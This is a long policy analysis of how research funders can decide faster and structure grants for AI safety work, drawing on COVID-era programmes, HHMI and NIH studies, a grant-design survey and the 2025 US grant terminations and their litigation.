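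A council without such a scheme may find it hard to speed up at short notice. UKRI hoped to decide on its COVID applications within two to six weeks but didn't always manage it. Technopolis' *Review of UKRI's response to COVID-19* attributes the delays to the number of applications and a shortage of money in late summer 2020, while the Treasury was considering UKRI's request to move funds. The review also found that UKRI had little ability to vary the length of awards according to the urgency of the question.

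RAPID would suit some AI safety work well. A grant of $200,000 could pay a small existing team to study a new model's behaviour for several months, and NSF would need no new powers. But NSF says the scheme is for proposals of "severe urgency", and its staff might not think the release of another AI model qualifies.

### RADx and its short stages

NIH's fastest programme, RADx-Tech, funded companies to make many more COVID tests by the autumn of 2020. It opened that April, days after Congress provided the money. NIH called its review process a "Shark Tank", after the television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. Many of the reviewers came from industry, and they helped applicants fix gaps in their proposals instead of rejecting the applicants. Successful applicants waited 35 days on average for their money.

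NIH then funded the work in phases. By January 2021, 47 projects had received Phase 1 funding, and 30 of them had moved on to Phase 2. The other 17 (36%) had not, though some may still have been finishing Phase 1. By comparison, ARPA-E ended about 11% of its projects early. Much of the gap may be because an ARPA-E project continues by default unless a director ends it, while a RADx company needed a new decision to continue.

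IFP credits RADx-Tech with helping to double test production around the turn of 2021. How much it helped is uncertain, because demand for tests was enormous and manufacturers had other reasons to expand.

RADx-Tech was easier to run than most research programmes for two reasons. First, NIH could quickly judge which projects should continue, because a COVID test either detects the virus or doesn't, and a factory either can or can't make a million of them. The branches of RADx that funded broader research moved more slowly. Second, the programme could depend on industry experts who spent 40 hours a week reviewing for little or no pay. People will do that in a pandemic, but AI progress has no obvious end date, and the Long-Term Future Fund's backlog shows what can happen when part-time reviewers have to keep going for years.

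An AI safety funder would find the phases easier to copy than the volunteers. For example, software that checks models for hidden backdoors could go through two or three short phases and be tested on the newest models in each one.

### Applicants as reviewers

Outside reviewers are often the slowest part of an ordinary grant decision. One large British funder has to send about ten invitations to get a single review, according to Wonkhe's *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*. Under distributed peer review, each applicant assesses several rival proposals as a condition of applying. The funder then has enough reviewers from the day the call closes, however many people apply.

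UKRI's trial cut about three months from assessment and decision, making the process 53 to 65% faster than its typical calls, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. The same percentage reduction would cut UKRI's median for applicant-led calls from 195 days to between 68 and 92, close to its target of 90. Times Higher Education reports that UKRI has promised to use the method more widely.

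The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had the same 140 proposals reviewed both by an ordinary panel and by the applicants themselves, a method called distributed review. The panel took 13 to 14 weeks and the applicants took six, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025). The 323 applicants read four or five proposals each, so each proposal had 9 to 12 readers on average.

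That number of readers is a real advantage. The UK Metascience Unit measured how consistently reviewers scored proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that it rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. This is about what the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, would predict. If r is the consistency of one reviewer's score, then the average of k reviewers has a consistency of

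R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.18, the formula gives 0.40 for three reviewers and 0.66 for nine. If Fast Grants' reviewers agreed about as often as UKRI's, three other reviewers might have picked rather different winners. The same is true of any slow panel that relies on three reviews. NSF has been moving towards fewer reviewers. According to a summary from Monmouth University, a newer rule allows a proposal to get only two reviews, one of them from inside the agency. The formula gives 0.31 for two reviewers.

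Nine reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice, so consistency doesn't show that they are right. The other evidence on quality also measures only agreement. In a European Southern Observatory trial, 167 astronomers who had applied for telescope time each assessed eight rival proposals. Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* reports that they agreed with one another about as often as the usual committees did. None of these trials seems to have compared the research that the two methods supported.

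Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals, and Science|Business' *Asking applicants to review competing bids is efficient* warns that funders need safeguards. The Volkswagen trial used a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores. If four reviewers give a proposal 8, 8, 7 and 7 out of 10 and a rival gives it 1, the ordinary mean is 6.2, but dropping the highest and lowest scores raises it to 7.3. Trimming protects against one hostile reviewer, but much less well against three friends who have agreed to help one another, which is a more likely problem in a field as small as AI safety.

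Distributed review would still have suited the first stage of the Alignment Project, when the UK AI Security Institute had a week to read more than 800 short applications. If each applicant had read nine others' applications of up to 1,200 words, each would have had about 11,000 words to read, which takes perhaps an hour, and the institute's staff would have been spared almost a million. The drawback is that nine competitors would have seen each idea.

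Other ways to decide sooner have less evidence behind them. Some funders draw lots among proposals near the cut-off, but the UK Metascience Unit ran trials and simulations and thought the evidence for this insufficient. AI could also do some of the reviewing. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* found in its own test that AI could support decisions comparable to human reviewers' at a tenth of the cost. But applicants would soon learn to write for AI reviewers, probably with help from the same models.

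### A project overtaken in its second year

All these methods save time only before the work begins. Suppose two funders receive the same proposal for a three-year project, one decides in a month and the other in six, and advances in AI make the plan obsolete two years after the application deadline. By then the faster funder's team has worked for 23 months and the slower funder's for 18. The extra five months may be enough to publish something while it still matters. But unless somebody reviews the project, both teams will spend at least another year on the obsolete plan.

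The table extends this to a three-year project that AI has a 1 in 24 chance of overtaking in each month after the deadline. The figures are averages.

| Time to award | Reviews | Months of work before AI overtakes the project | Months paid for afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| 1 month | None | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 months | Yearly | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 month | Yearly | 17.7 | 5.4 |

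Deciding faster gives the team about three more useful months. Yearly reviews give it none, but they save the funder 15 months of spending if the decision was slow and 13 if it was fast. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of reviews because they assume that reviews cost nothing and that reviewers always notice when AI has overtaken a project. They also assume that the slow funder doesn't recheck the plan before paying. The funder should recheck it, because AI will have overtaken about 23% of these projects during a six-month wait, and an afternoon with the latest model might be enough to find out.

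Fast Grants hardly faced this problem, because it funded work that could help within six months. But it ran into delays that no funder controls. Very few of the American drug trials it funded took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

Fast Grants worked well as a first step towards longer grants. Maguire's study of COVID-19 in children later won money from Canada's public health research funder. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, also won money from that funder after using a Fast Grant to develop a vaccine and collect early data, which he couldn't have paid for with existing cancer grants. An AI safety funder could do the same by quickly granting $50,000 for a first experiment on a new model, and keep its slower, more careful review for the teams whose results deserve three years of support.

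Collison and Hsu drew a similar conclusion about their own giving. In late 2021 they helped launch the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre in California that Borthwick says was informed by what they learned from Fast Grants. It funds scientists for renewable eight-year terms and lets them change direction whenever they like.

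## Long and short grants: HHMI, the NIH and a survey experiment

The Arc Institute's eight-year terms resemble a much older scheme at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research. Economists have compared HHMI's scientists with others who relied on NIH grants, to see whether patient funding makes people bolder. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two funders differ in much more than grant length.

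### Two ways to fund a laboratory

HHMI appoints established researchers, called Investigators, to seven-year terms, which it can renew indefinitely. It employs them directly and pays for their research, while they keep their laboratories and academic posts at their universities. Each of the 26 Investigators appointed in 2024 will receive about $11m over seven years, according to Harvard Medical School. Caltech's *Two New Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigators Named* reports that HHMI chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants.

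HHMI says it funds "people, not projects". At a workshop summarised in UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026), scientists with HHMI funding advised applicants to describe two or three broad directions and to say if an approach might fail. HHMI doesn't require the scientists it funds to complete every aim, and they can hold NIH grants at the same time.

HHMI's first review of its Investigators is lenient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) reports that Investigators thought reviewers cared more about whether they had started uncertain new projects than about their achievements. The second review depended much more on results. The science blog Nintil puts HHMI's renewal rate above 80% and the median length of support at 16 years.

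HHMI also ends its funding gradually. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, an Investigator who fails a review normally keeps their full salary and laboratory budget for two more years to give them time to find other funding. Someone who fails the first review usually gets nine years of support in total. An Investigator who has passed at least two reviews can ask to skip the next one and leave gradually, over up to five years.

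NIH's standard project grant, the R01, gives researchers less security. *Research Project (R01)* allows one to five yearly budget periods, after which the researcher has to compete again. Applicants set out specific aims, and reviewers expect early data. NIH funded 13.0% of applications for R01s and equivalent grants in 2025, down from 18.7% in 2024 (NIH, 2026).

| | HHMI Investigator | NIH R01 |
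|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Application | Broad research programme | Specific aims |
| Chance of renewal, according to Nintil | Over 80% | From about 30% |
| After a failed renewal | Usually 2 more years of salary and laboratory budget | No standard phase-out |

### What changed after an HHMI appointment

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had on average 2.28 times as many papers among the most-cited 1% as the NIH-funded scientists.

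To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from facts such as career age, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers they had led. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

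If HHMI scientists went from two top papers each to four, while the weighted comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one top paper per scientist. The subtraction removes both lasting differences in talent and changes that affected everyone. But if the HHMI scientists were already improving faster than the comparison group, it would look as if HHMI had helped them even if it hadn't.

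On the researchers' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that, after adjusting for publication date, had fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. They worked on newer topics than the comparison group and changed topics more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

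Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as evidence that scientists took more risks, as Manso's model predicts. But total output rose by 39%, so if the estimates are comparable, flops made up about the same share of papers as before. Greater risk-taking should have raised that share. The change in topics is better evidence of exploration, although Nintil points out that the difference in topic novelty was not statistically significant under the more robust of the paper's methods.

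### Rising stars

HHMI may simply have picked people who were about to do their best work. It interviews candidates, and its judges can read their papers and ask colleagues about them. The economists had mostly career statistics to work with. Their model explained only 16% of the variation in who won an appointment, and Nintil doubts that the rest was chance.

The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method. The 96% figure comes from a version that, according to Nintil, is more easily distorted by trends that began before the appointment. The simpler before-and-after comparison gives 43%.

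A rough check on the unadjusted figures gives a result closer to the lower number. By the end of their careers, the HHMI scientists had 2.65 times as many top papers as the comparison group, up from 2.28 times before appointment. If the later figure covers whole careers, and the comparison group wrote as many top papers after the appointment date as before it, the ratio for the later papers alone would be about 3.0, which is about a third higher than before appointment.

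Azoulay and colleagues responded to the charge that HHMI had picked scientists who were already more likely to explore. The groups were well matched at the start on the novelty of their topics and the breadth of journals citing them. Similar panels had chosen the early-career prize winners, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be much better at spotting exploratory scientists. Universities also nominated candidates at the time, which made it harder for adventurous scientists to put themselves forward. Nintil replies that a university would nominate the kind of person it knew HHMI liked.

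These answers make a real effect plausible, but they don't support the 96% figure. A funder that expects longer grants to double its breakthroughs will probably be disappointed, especially if it already picks good people.

### Prestige, money and time

An HHMI appointment is also an honour, and scientists may cite a famous colleague more often for the same work. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) tested this with papers that HHMI scientists had published before their appointments. The appointment couldn't have improved those papers, so any extra citations had to come from the scientist's new status. The papers gained only a few more citations than closely matched papers by other leading contenders, and only for a short time.

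Fame alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the rise in top papers, though it can still help by attracting better students. HHMI scientists trained almost five times as many future prize winners as the comparison group, and some of their novel work may have come from adventurous students who chose an HHMI laboratory.

The extra money is harder to rule out, but an evaluation of NIH's Pioneer Award, which Nintil reviews, offers a partial test. The award gives people with bold ideas about $700,000 a year for up to five years, while the average R01 was almost half that size. Ninety-four experts rated papers by the first 35 Pioneers, by HHMI Investigators and by scientists with ordinary grants. The Pioneers did about as well as the Investigators and better than closely matched R01 holders.

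For the cost of the Pioneer awards, though, the NIH could have funded enough randomly chosen R01s to produce about twice as many papers, and usually more total citations. The Pioneers' advantage was in very highly cited papers, which the evaluation didn't compare per dollar. A funder that wants a few exceptional results might still prefer the Pioneer Award, but one that needs many competent safety tests probably shouldn't.

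Grant length may explain less than HHMI's reputation suggests. The scientists in the 2011 study probably had five-year terms, since HHMI moved to seven years only in 2018. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* calls that change a first for the programme. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 as lasting three years, but they used grants going back to 1960. Nintil found that fewer than 10% of R01s were still that short by 2011.

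The bigger difference was in renewal rates. At an 80% renewal rate, a scientist has a 64% chance of passing two reviews in a row, compared with 9% at a 30% rate. NIH grantees can reduce the risk of losing all their funding by holding several grants, but an Investigator could plan for 15 years even though funding was guaranteed for only five at a time. A funder might get much of the benefit of a long grant from a shorter one with a high, published renewal rate, as long as researchers trusted it to keep renewing.

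### A grant of random size and length

The HHMI appointments can't be rerun without their money and prestige, but researchers can be asked in a survey about hypothetical grants that differ only in size and length. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at about 150 American universities and other research institutions. They emailed 131,672 people and used answers from 4,175 who did research, in fields from engineering to the humanities.

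Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2m, lasting from two to ten years. The survey software chose the amount and the length at random. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow. The table converts the published estimates into two examples, a grant that lasts seven years instead of three and one that is twice as large.

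| Change | Share who chose it | Seven years instead of three | Twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61% | +1.5 points | **+1.8 points** |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | **−4.7** | **−1.7** |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | +1.5 | −0.2 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Longer and larger grants both made professors care less about speed. Myers and Tham infer that scientists race partly for money. In AI safety, part of the hurry comes from the pace of AI progress, so a funder might not want a team to care less about speed. But a drop of five points is small for a grant more than twice as long.

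The effect of grant length on willingness to take risks differed between professors with tenure, meaning a permanent post, and those without it. For each roughly 2.7-fold increase in length, the effect was about 10 points higher among tenured professors than among those without tenure. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to zero, going from three years to seven would raise the share of tenured professors choosing risk by perhaps four or five points. The share among the others would stay the same or fall slightly.

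HHMI's results fit this pattern, because its scientists had tenure or were clearly on course for it. Many AI safety researchers work for small non-profits or live from grant to grant. If they respond like professors without tenure, a longer grant by itself won't make them bolder. They may also need some of the job security of tenure. HHMI provides some of this security by employing its scientists and paying them for two years after a failed review.

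### Would researchers give up money for time?

In the second part of the survey, professors saw a short grant and said how small a longer one could be before they would prefer the short one. Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant depends on its amount A and its duration D in this way:

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

Here α is how much the person values grants in general, and γ is the weight on money as opposed to time. They estimated γ at 0.77. A typical professor would then accept a seven-year grant in place of a three-year grant of $500,000 if the longer grant were at least about $387,000. An extra 1% of money was worth over three times as much as an extra 1% of time.

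AI safety researchers may care more about grant length than the surveyed professors did, because grants and other temporary money paid only about 16% of the average professor's salary. A researcher whose whole salary comes from one grant has much more to lose when it ends. Myers and Tham's model also predicts that people who are more averse to risk, or who find it harder to raise other money, will give more weight to a grant's length.

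Some professors do value stability highly. In 2015 NIH introduced a grant called MIRA that offers less money for longer. In slides on the same survey, Tham and Myers (2023) quote a recipient who could now make commitments to new postdocs even near the end of a grant.

Stated choices can't prove that anyone would act this way. A professor may like the idea of taking risks and still choose a safe project when a student needs a publication. Respondents also had to pick exactly two changes, so the survey measures their priorities and can't show whether a longer grant would improve research. Only 3.3% of those contacted finished the survey, although they closely resembled the rest in funding and publications, and the salaries they reported mostly matched public records.

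The survey experiment assigned grant length at random, so talent, prestige and money can't explain its results, as they could in the HHMI study. Both studies are consistent with longer funding encouraging secure, successful scientists to take more risks. But the survey effects are small, which suggests that much of HHMI's apparent success came from whom it chose or what else it gave them. The survey gives little reason to think that HHMI's money led its scientists to new topics, because larger grants, if anything, made professors less likely to change direction.

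### The price of doing this widely

HHMI has remained small and selective, and Azoulay has said it is unclear how well the model would scale. The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* reported 22 Investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley in late 2024, while 20 institutions had one each. A programme ten times larger would have to appoint people with weaker records, who might achieve less with the same freedom.

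Canada came closer to a large-scale test. Its main public funder of health research spent about a sixth of its budget on seven-year Foundation Grants, which largely funded people rather than projects. It then decided to close the scheme, citing unequal success rates across researcher groups, fields and institutions. As of 2020, nobody seemed to have analysed whether the grants had led to better science, according to Nintil.

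Long funding commitments also reduce the number of new ones a funder can make. In fiscal year 2025, NIH began paying for more of its grants in full at the start, as ARPA-E does by setting money aside. NIH says it has continued to do so (NIH, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* finds that this probably contributed to a fall in the number of awards, even though NIH spent more on awards than in recent years. R01-type awards fell from 7,000 to 5,471 while applications rose by 12%. If NIH had still made 7,000 awards, the success rate would have been 16.7% instead of 13.0%, so the drop in awards accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the success rate.

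Much of the drop in new grants is temporary. Suppose a council makes 100 five-year grants a year and pays them in yearly instalments. If it switches to paying each grant in full up front without a bigger budget, it can make only 20 new grants in the first year, because instalments on old grants use up four-fifths of its money. The number then rises by 20 a year and returns to 100 in the fifth year. That makes 300 grants over the five years instead of 500. An AI safety funder might decide the switch isn't worth it if it thinks the next few years matter most. Paying up front also doesn't protect researchers if the government can still terminate their grants, as it did with many in 2025.

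HHMI's calls have also become rare. UC Davis' *HHMI Competitions* lists the Investigator competition as held every five years and the next one as opening in September 2027. At the recent rate METR measured, AI's time horizon would double about 14 times between calls. An AI safety funder could offer terms as long as HHMI's and still appoint a few people every year.

### Keeping the person and changing the question

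For a fast-moving field, the most useful feature of HHMI's funding is that it supports scientists for seven years without tying them to a fixed research plan. If AI overtakes a project, the scientist can start another immediately, with the same staff and no new application. A scientist with an R01 has committed to specific aims and will soon have to compete for funding again based on the results.

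Researchers who are free to change direction won't necessarily do so. In an earlier evaluation of the Pioneer Award, 7 of 21 recipients said they had changed what they planned to research. The rest may have had good reasons to continue, since questions in biology don't become obsolete every few months. But researchers also grow attached to their methods, and someone who has spent ten years on one technique may be especially slow to admit that a new AI model has replaced it.

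HHMI's reviews would be too infrequent to catch this, because seven years is about 19 doublings at METR's recent rate. An AI safety funder could keep the long commitment but discuss with researchers each year whether their question is still worth asking, without making anyone's salary depend on the answer. Manso's model supports this kind of feedback.

HHMI already uses a "deletion test" that would suit such a conversation. The test is whether others would answer the same scientific questions on a similar timetable without this investigator. For an AI safety researcher, "others" should include next year's AI models.

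An AI safety funder would find it harder than HHMI does to choose the right people. HHMI considers only those who have held an independent faculty post for at least seven years, and probably few AI safety researchers have a record that long. HHMI's scheme for newer faculty, the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, may be a better template. It appoints scholars for five years and offers five more if they pass an evaluation at the midpoint.

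None of these studies covers AI safety. The HHMI and Pioneer evidence comes from biomedicine, and the survey from university professors, whose jobs are mostly more secure than those of people living on grants. A similar study of AI safety grants would take a long time if it relied on citations. Azoulay and colleagues published their results 16 years after the last scientists in their sample joined HHMI, and the same delay for people funded in 2026 would mean results in 2042. Funders could learn something much sooner by randomly offering some successful applicants two-year grants and others five-year grants, with the same yearly budget, and recording how often each group changes its research question.

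## The US grant terminations of 2025

A long grant gives researchers security only if the funder keeps its promise. In 2025 the US government ended thousands of research grants early, mainly because it no longer wanted to fund their subjects. ARPA-E ends projects that miss milestones, and ARIA stopped its competition because of AI progress, but neither reason had much to do with the US terminations. They are the best recent evidence of what happens when a funder ends grants regardless of how the work is going.

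### Form letters

In January 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. One required agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed. Other orders required them to look for grants they could cut to save money. NIH began ending grants in February, including grants on DEI, gender identity, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, according to the University of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025).

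NSF followed in April with a form letter telling grantees that their awards were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities". An appeals court opinion attached to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* quotes the letter.

The fullest counts of terminated grants come from outside the government. Oliveira et al. (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, counted 2,291 active grants that NIH ended between February and August 2025. NIH had promised $5.08bn through these grants and withdrew $2.45bn of it, about $1.1m per grant.

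Grant Witness, a project run by researchers and volunteers, also counts money that NIH froze at particular universities. By this wider definition, the disrupted grants had $7.53bn unspent when the disruption began. Grant Witness's *NIH data updates* (2026) reports that $530m of this was in grants still terminated or frozen in June 2026. NIH had therefore restored about 93% of the disrupted grants by value.

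The figures for NSF are less reliable. Granted AI (2026) reports 1,752 terminated grants worth about $1.4bn, but it dates them to late 2025 and early 2026, which doesn't fit the April letters. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) puts the lost funding at $693m. The $1.4bn figure may include money that researchers had already spent or that NSF later restored.

Published accounts of the terminations don't seem to name any AI safety or AI evaluation grant, but there may have been some, since nobody appears to have published a search of the grant lists for such work. By Granted AI's count, two-thirds of the terminated NSF grants were in education or the social sciences, so technical AI safety was probably at less risk than most fields, though research on racial or gender bias in AI systems was probably at more.

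### Is ending a grant like refusing one?

The administration argues that choosing research always means favoring some ideas over others. In earlier cases, the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning advice that excluded abortion, and let an arts agency consider "decency and respect" when choosing between applicants. The Department of Justice reasons that if the government may refuse to fund an idea, it may also stop funding it, and that researchers can still pursue the idea with other money. It adds that voters expect a new government to spend differently, and that outgoing administrations would have a reason to "rush multiyear grants out the door" if new ones couldn't end them.

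This last argument has some force in AI safety, where the assumptions about the technology behind a five-year promise can easily become outdated before the five years are over. But a rejected applicant loses the time spent on a proposal, while a termination affects people who have already taken jobs, recruited patients or turned down other funding.

Six University of California researchers sued on behalf of their colleagues, arguing that agencies had punished them for their views by terminating grants, and had sent form letters without considering how much people had come to rely on the grants. The states argued that agencies were using an obscure regulation to take away money that Congress had set aside for particular purposes.

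The researchers' lawyers, Farella Braun + Martel, also report some damaging admissions in *Thakur v. Trump*. Agencies ended grants without moving the money to other grant programmes. The Department of Energy ended 283 grants in states that had voted for Kamala Harris and spared 340 in states that had voted for Trump, purely because of those votes. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the government was using its power to change priorities as a way to reward and punish states.

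### What the grant rules allow

The agencies relied on 2 CFR 200.340, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that is part of the general grant rules issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The version in *Termination* (2023) let an agency end an award, as far as the law allowed, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

A 2024 revision made this power depend on the terms of each award. The current text, in the government's online eCFR, also requires agencies to state every ground for termination "clearly and unambiguously" in those terms. An agency that wants to end a newer grant therefore has to look first for a ground in the grant agreement.

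The rule doesn't specify whether "priorities" includes ones an agency adopts after making the award. On 17 July 2026, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts ruled that it does not, according to Lawyers Weekly (2026). NSF was among the defendants. But the judgment only declares what the rule means. It doesn't restore grants that agencies had already ended, and two other claims in the case are still pending, as The College Investor notes.

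Under Talwani's reading, an agency could probably still end a grant for a project that AI progress has overtaken. If a general AI model can find the security flaws that an NSF-funded tool was meant to find, the project no longer serves NSF's goal of safer software, even though that goal hasn't changed. NSF would have a good argument for ending the grant, especially if the award had listed being overtaken by AI as a ground for termination. No court seems to have considered such a case.

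### Which court hears the claim

Grantees also had to find a court with the power to help them. In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that hundreds of NIH terminations were "void and illegal" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Young ordered NIH to restore the grants, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order.

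The Supreme Court partly suspended Young's order on 21 August 2025. It let NIH go ahead with terminations worth $783m, but left in place the ruling against the guidance behind them. SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) reports that four justices would have left the whole order standing and four would have suspended all of it. Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court’s Jurisdictional Ruling* (2025) points out that Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on both parts, based on a view of the courts' powers that no other justice shared.

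Grantees can challenge an agency's policy in a federal district court, but they now have to challenge the termination of a grant in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. Challenging both takes two lawsuits. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the terminations were lawful.

In the California case, this split left researchers who had received no real explanation with less protection than those whose views the government had openly rejected. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered agencies to restore two groups of grants, those ended under the DEI orders and those ended by form letter without a specific explanation. In May 2026 the appeals court kept the protection for the first group, because the government had probably violated the researchers' freedom of speech. It removed the protection for the second, because those claims probably belonged in the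 Court of Federal Claims. An AI safety team that received a form letter would probably fall into the second group.

On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, and no justice publicly dissented, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). The lawsuit is still going 19 months after the letters. At METR's recent rate, AI's time horizon would double more than four times in that period.

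Grantees who win in court may still not get their money. In August 2026, an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

### Termination for convenience

While these cases were under way, the administration tried to change the terms of future grants. On 7 August 2025 Trump signed *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that seeks termination-for-convenience clauses in discretionary grants. Such a clause lets an agency end a grant it no longer wants, even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. The law firm Crowell & Moring argued in *Grant Slam* (2025) that the order "effectively concedes" that most existing grants gave agencies no such power.

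On 29 May 2026, OMB proposed a rule to carry out the order. Senior political appointees would also review every discretionary award before an agency made it, adding a step to an already slow process. Senate Democrats objected that OMB was exceeding its powers and weakening Congress's control of spending.

Congress then blocked the rule in a temporary spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension* (2026). The block lasts until 11 December 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) urges Congress to make it permanent. Dorsey & Whitney's *Court Limits Termination of Existing Grants* warns that if OMB finalises the rule, Talwani's judgment may not protect grants awarded under the new terms.

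| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump signs the first orders on DEI |
| February 2025 | NIH begins ending grants |
| April 2025 | NSF sends form letters |
| June 2025 | Judges in Massachusetts and California order agencies to restore grants |
| 7 August 2025 | Trump orders termination-for-convenience terms |
| 21 August 2025 | The Supreme Court sends NIH grantees to the Court of Federal Claims |
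| 26 May 2026 | An appeals court upholds part of the California order |
| 29 May 2026 | OMB proposes its new rule |
| 17 July 2026 | Talwani rules against using later priorities |
| 2 September 2026 | Trump signs the law that blocks OMB's rule until 11 December |
| 16 November 2026 | The Supreme Court declines the California appeal |

### What the interruptions did

Restoring a grant doesn't bring back staff who have already been let go. WGLT (2026), a public radio station, interviewed Eddy, a researcher who had to let go almost all of more than a dozen staff over the following year. Eddy could not find out the grant's status and suspected that NIH had told its programme officer not to talk.

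Funding interruptions are especially harmful to clinical trials. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health*, a 2026 review article, reports that more than 380 NIH-funded trials were disrupted. It warns that an interruption can irreparably damage a trial even if a court later reverses the termination. A trial that stops early may have too few participants to answer its question. *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency* argues that such a trial has exposed people to risk without enough scientific benefit to justify it. Some AI safety research has a similar weakness. A three-month gap could ruin a study that follows how people use a chatbot over six months, and the chatbot's developer might have replaced it by the time funding resumed.

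There is less evidence on careers. Oliveira et al. compared how the terminations affected different groups of researchers, and argue that doctoral students, postdocs and assistant professors are the most vulnerable because they typically depend on a single grant. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* used Grant Witness records up to October 2025 to describe what happened to grants for doctoral students. Such studies show who lost money, but measuring the effect on careers would require following those people and comparing them with similar researchers who kept their grants.

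Oliveira et al. also found that researchers had already spent nearly 52% of the money on the terminated grants, and judged that this spending was probably wasted. That may be too pessimistic, since some teams will have had results to publish. But the figure shows how expensive it is to stop grants halfway without checking which ones are close to producing results.

The effect on future applications could matter more than any of this. Researchers who fear termination could choose safer projects, as Manso's model predicts. They could also avoid certain subjects or words, which would not improve their research. Nobody seems to have measured either response.

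### Safeguards for stopping overtaken work

An AI safety funder still needs a way to stop projects that AI has overtaken, but it should not make every grantee feel insecure. An older Justice Department guide, the Office of Justice Programs' *Termination for Convenience*, contains useful protections. The agency gives written notice and a reason, allows reasonable time to close the project, and tells the grantee about the right to appeal. The time estimates below are rough and were made for this report.

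| Safeguard | How it could work | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | The award states what would trigger a stop | None when stopping; about a week before the call opens |
| Named decision-maker | One person decides, with a named deputy | None |
| Written reasons | The funder explains the decision for this grant and shares any test results | 2 weeks |
| Notice | The team can reply or propose a new plan | 30 days |
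| Appeal | Someone outside the programme decides | None if it fits within the notice period; otherwise up to 30 days |
| Wind-down money | The funder pays salaries for three months after the grant ends | None for the decision, but the funder recovers less money |

Without a late appeal, the whole process takes about 44 days, or a third of METR's recent doubling time. The average delay before a yearly review reveals the problem is much longer, so cutting the notice period would be a poor way to save time.

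The safeguards are affordable too. Suppose AI overtakes a three-year project after one year, when £2m of its £3m budget is left. Spending at the normal rate for another 44 days costs about £120,000. If salaries make up 70% of the budget, paying them for three more months costs another £175,000. The funder still recovers about £1.7m, or 85% of what was left.

Written criteria are the hardest part to get right. If the award names one test score, a model may pass the test without being able to do the job. A criterion as vague as "agency priorities" protects nobody. Workable criteria might let the funder stop a project when a publicly available model can produce its main result to an agreed standard, or when the systems it studies are no longer in use and the method doesn't work on their successors. The funder would test for these conditions with the team present and publish the result. ARIA's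 director acted on a forecast, which is harder to check, so a forecast alone should probably trigger a review instead of a termination.

The named decision-maker should be someone the team can reach, unlike Eddy's programme officer. The funder should also commit to spending the recovered money on other AI safety research. Otherwise grantees may suspect that talk of AI progress is an excuse for budget cuts.

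During the notice period, the team should be able to propose a new research question and, if the funder agrees, keep the remaining money. An appeal should cover whether the funder applied its criterion correctly, not whether the research is worthwhile.

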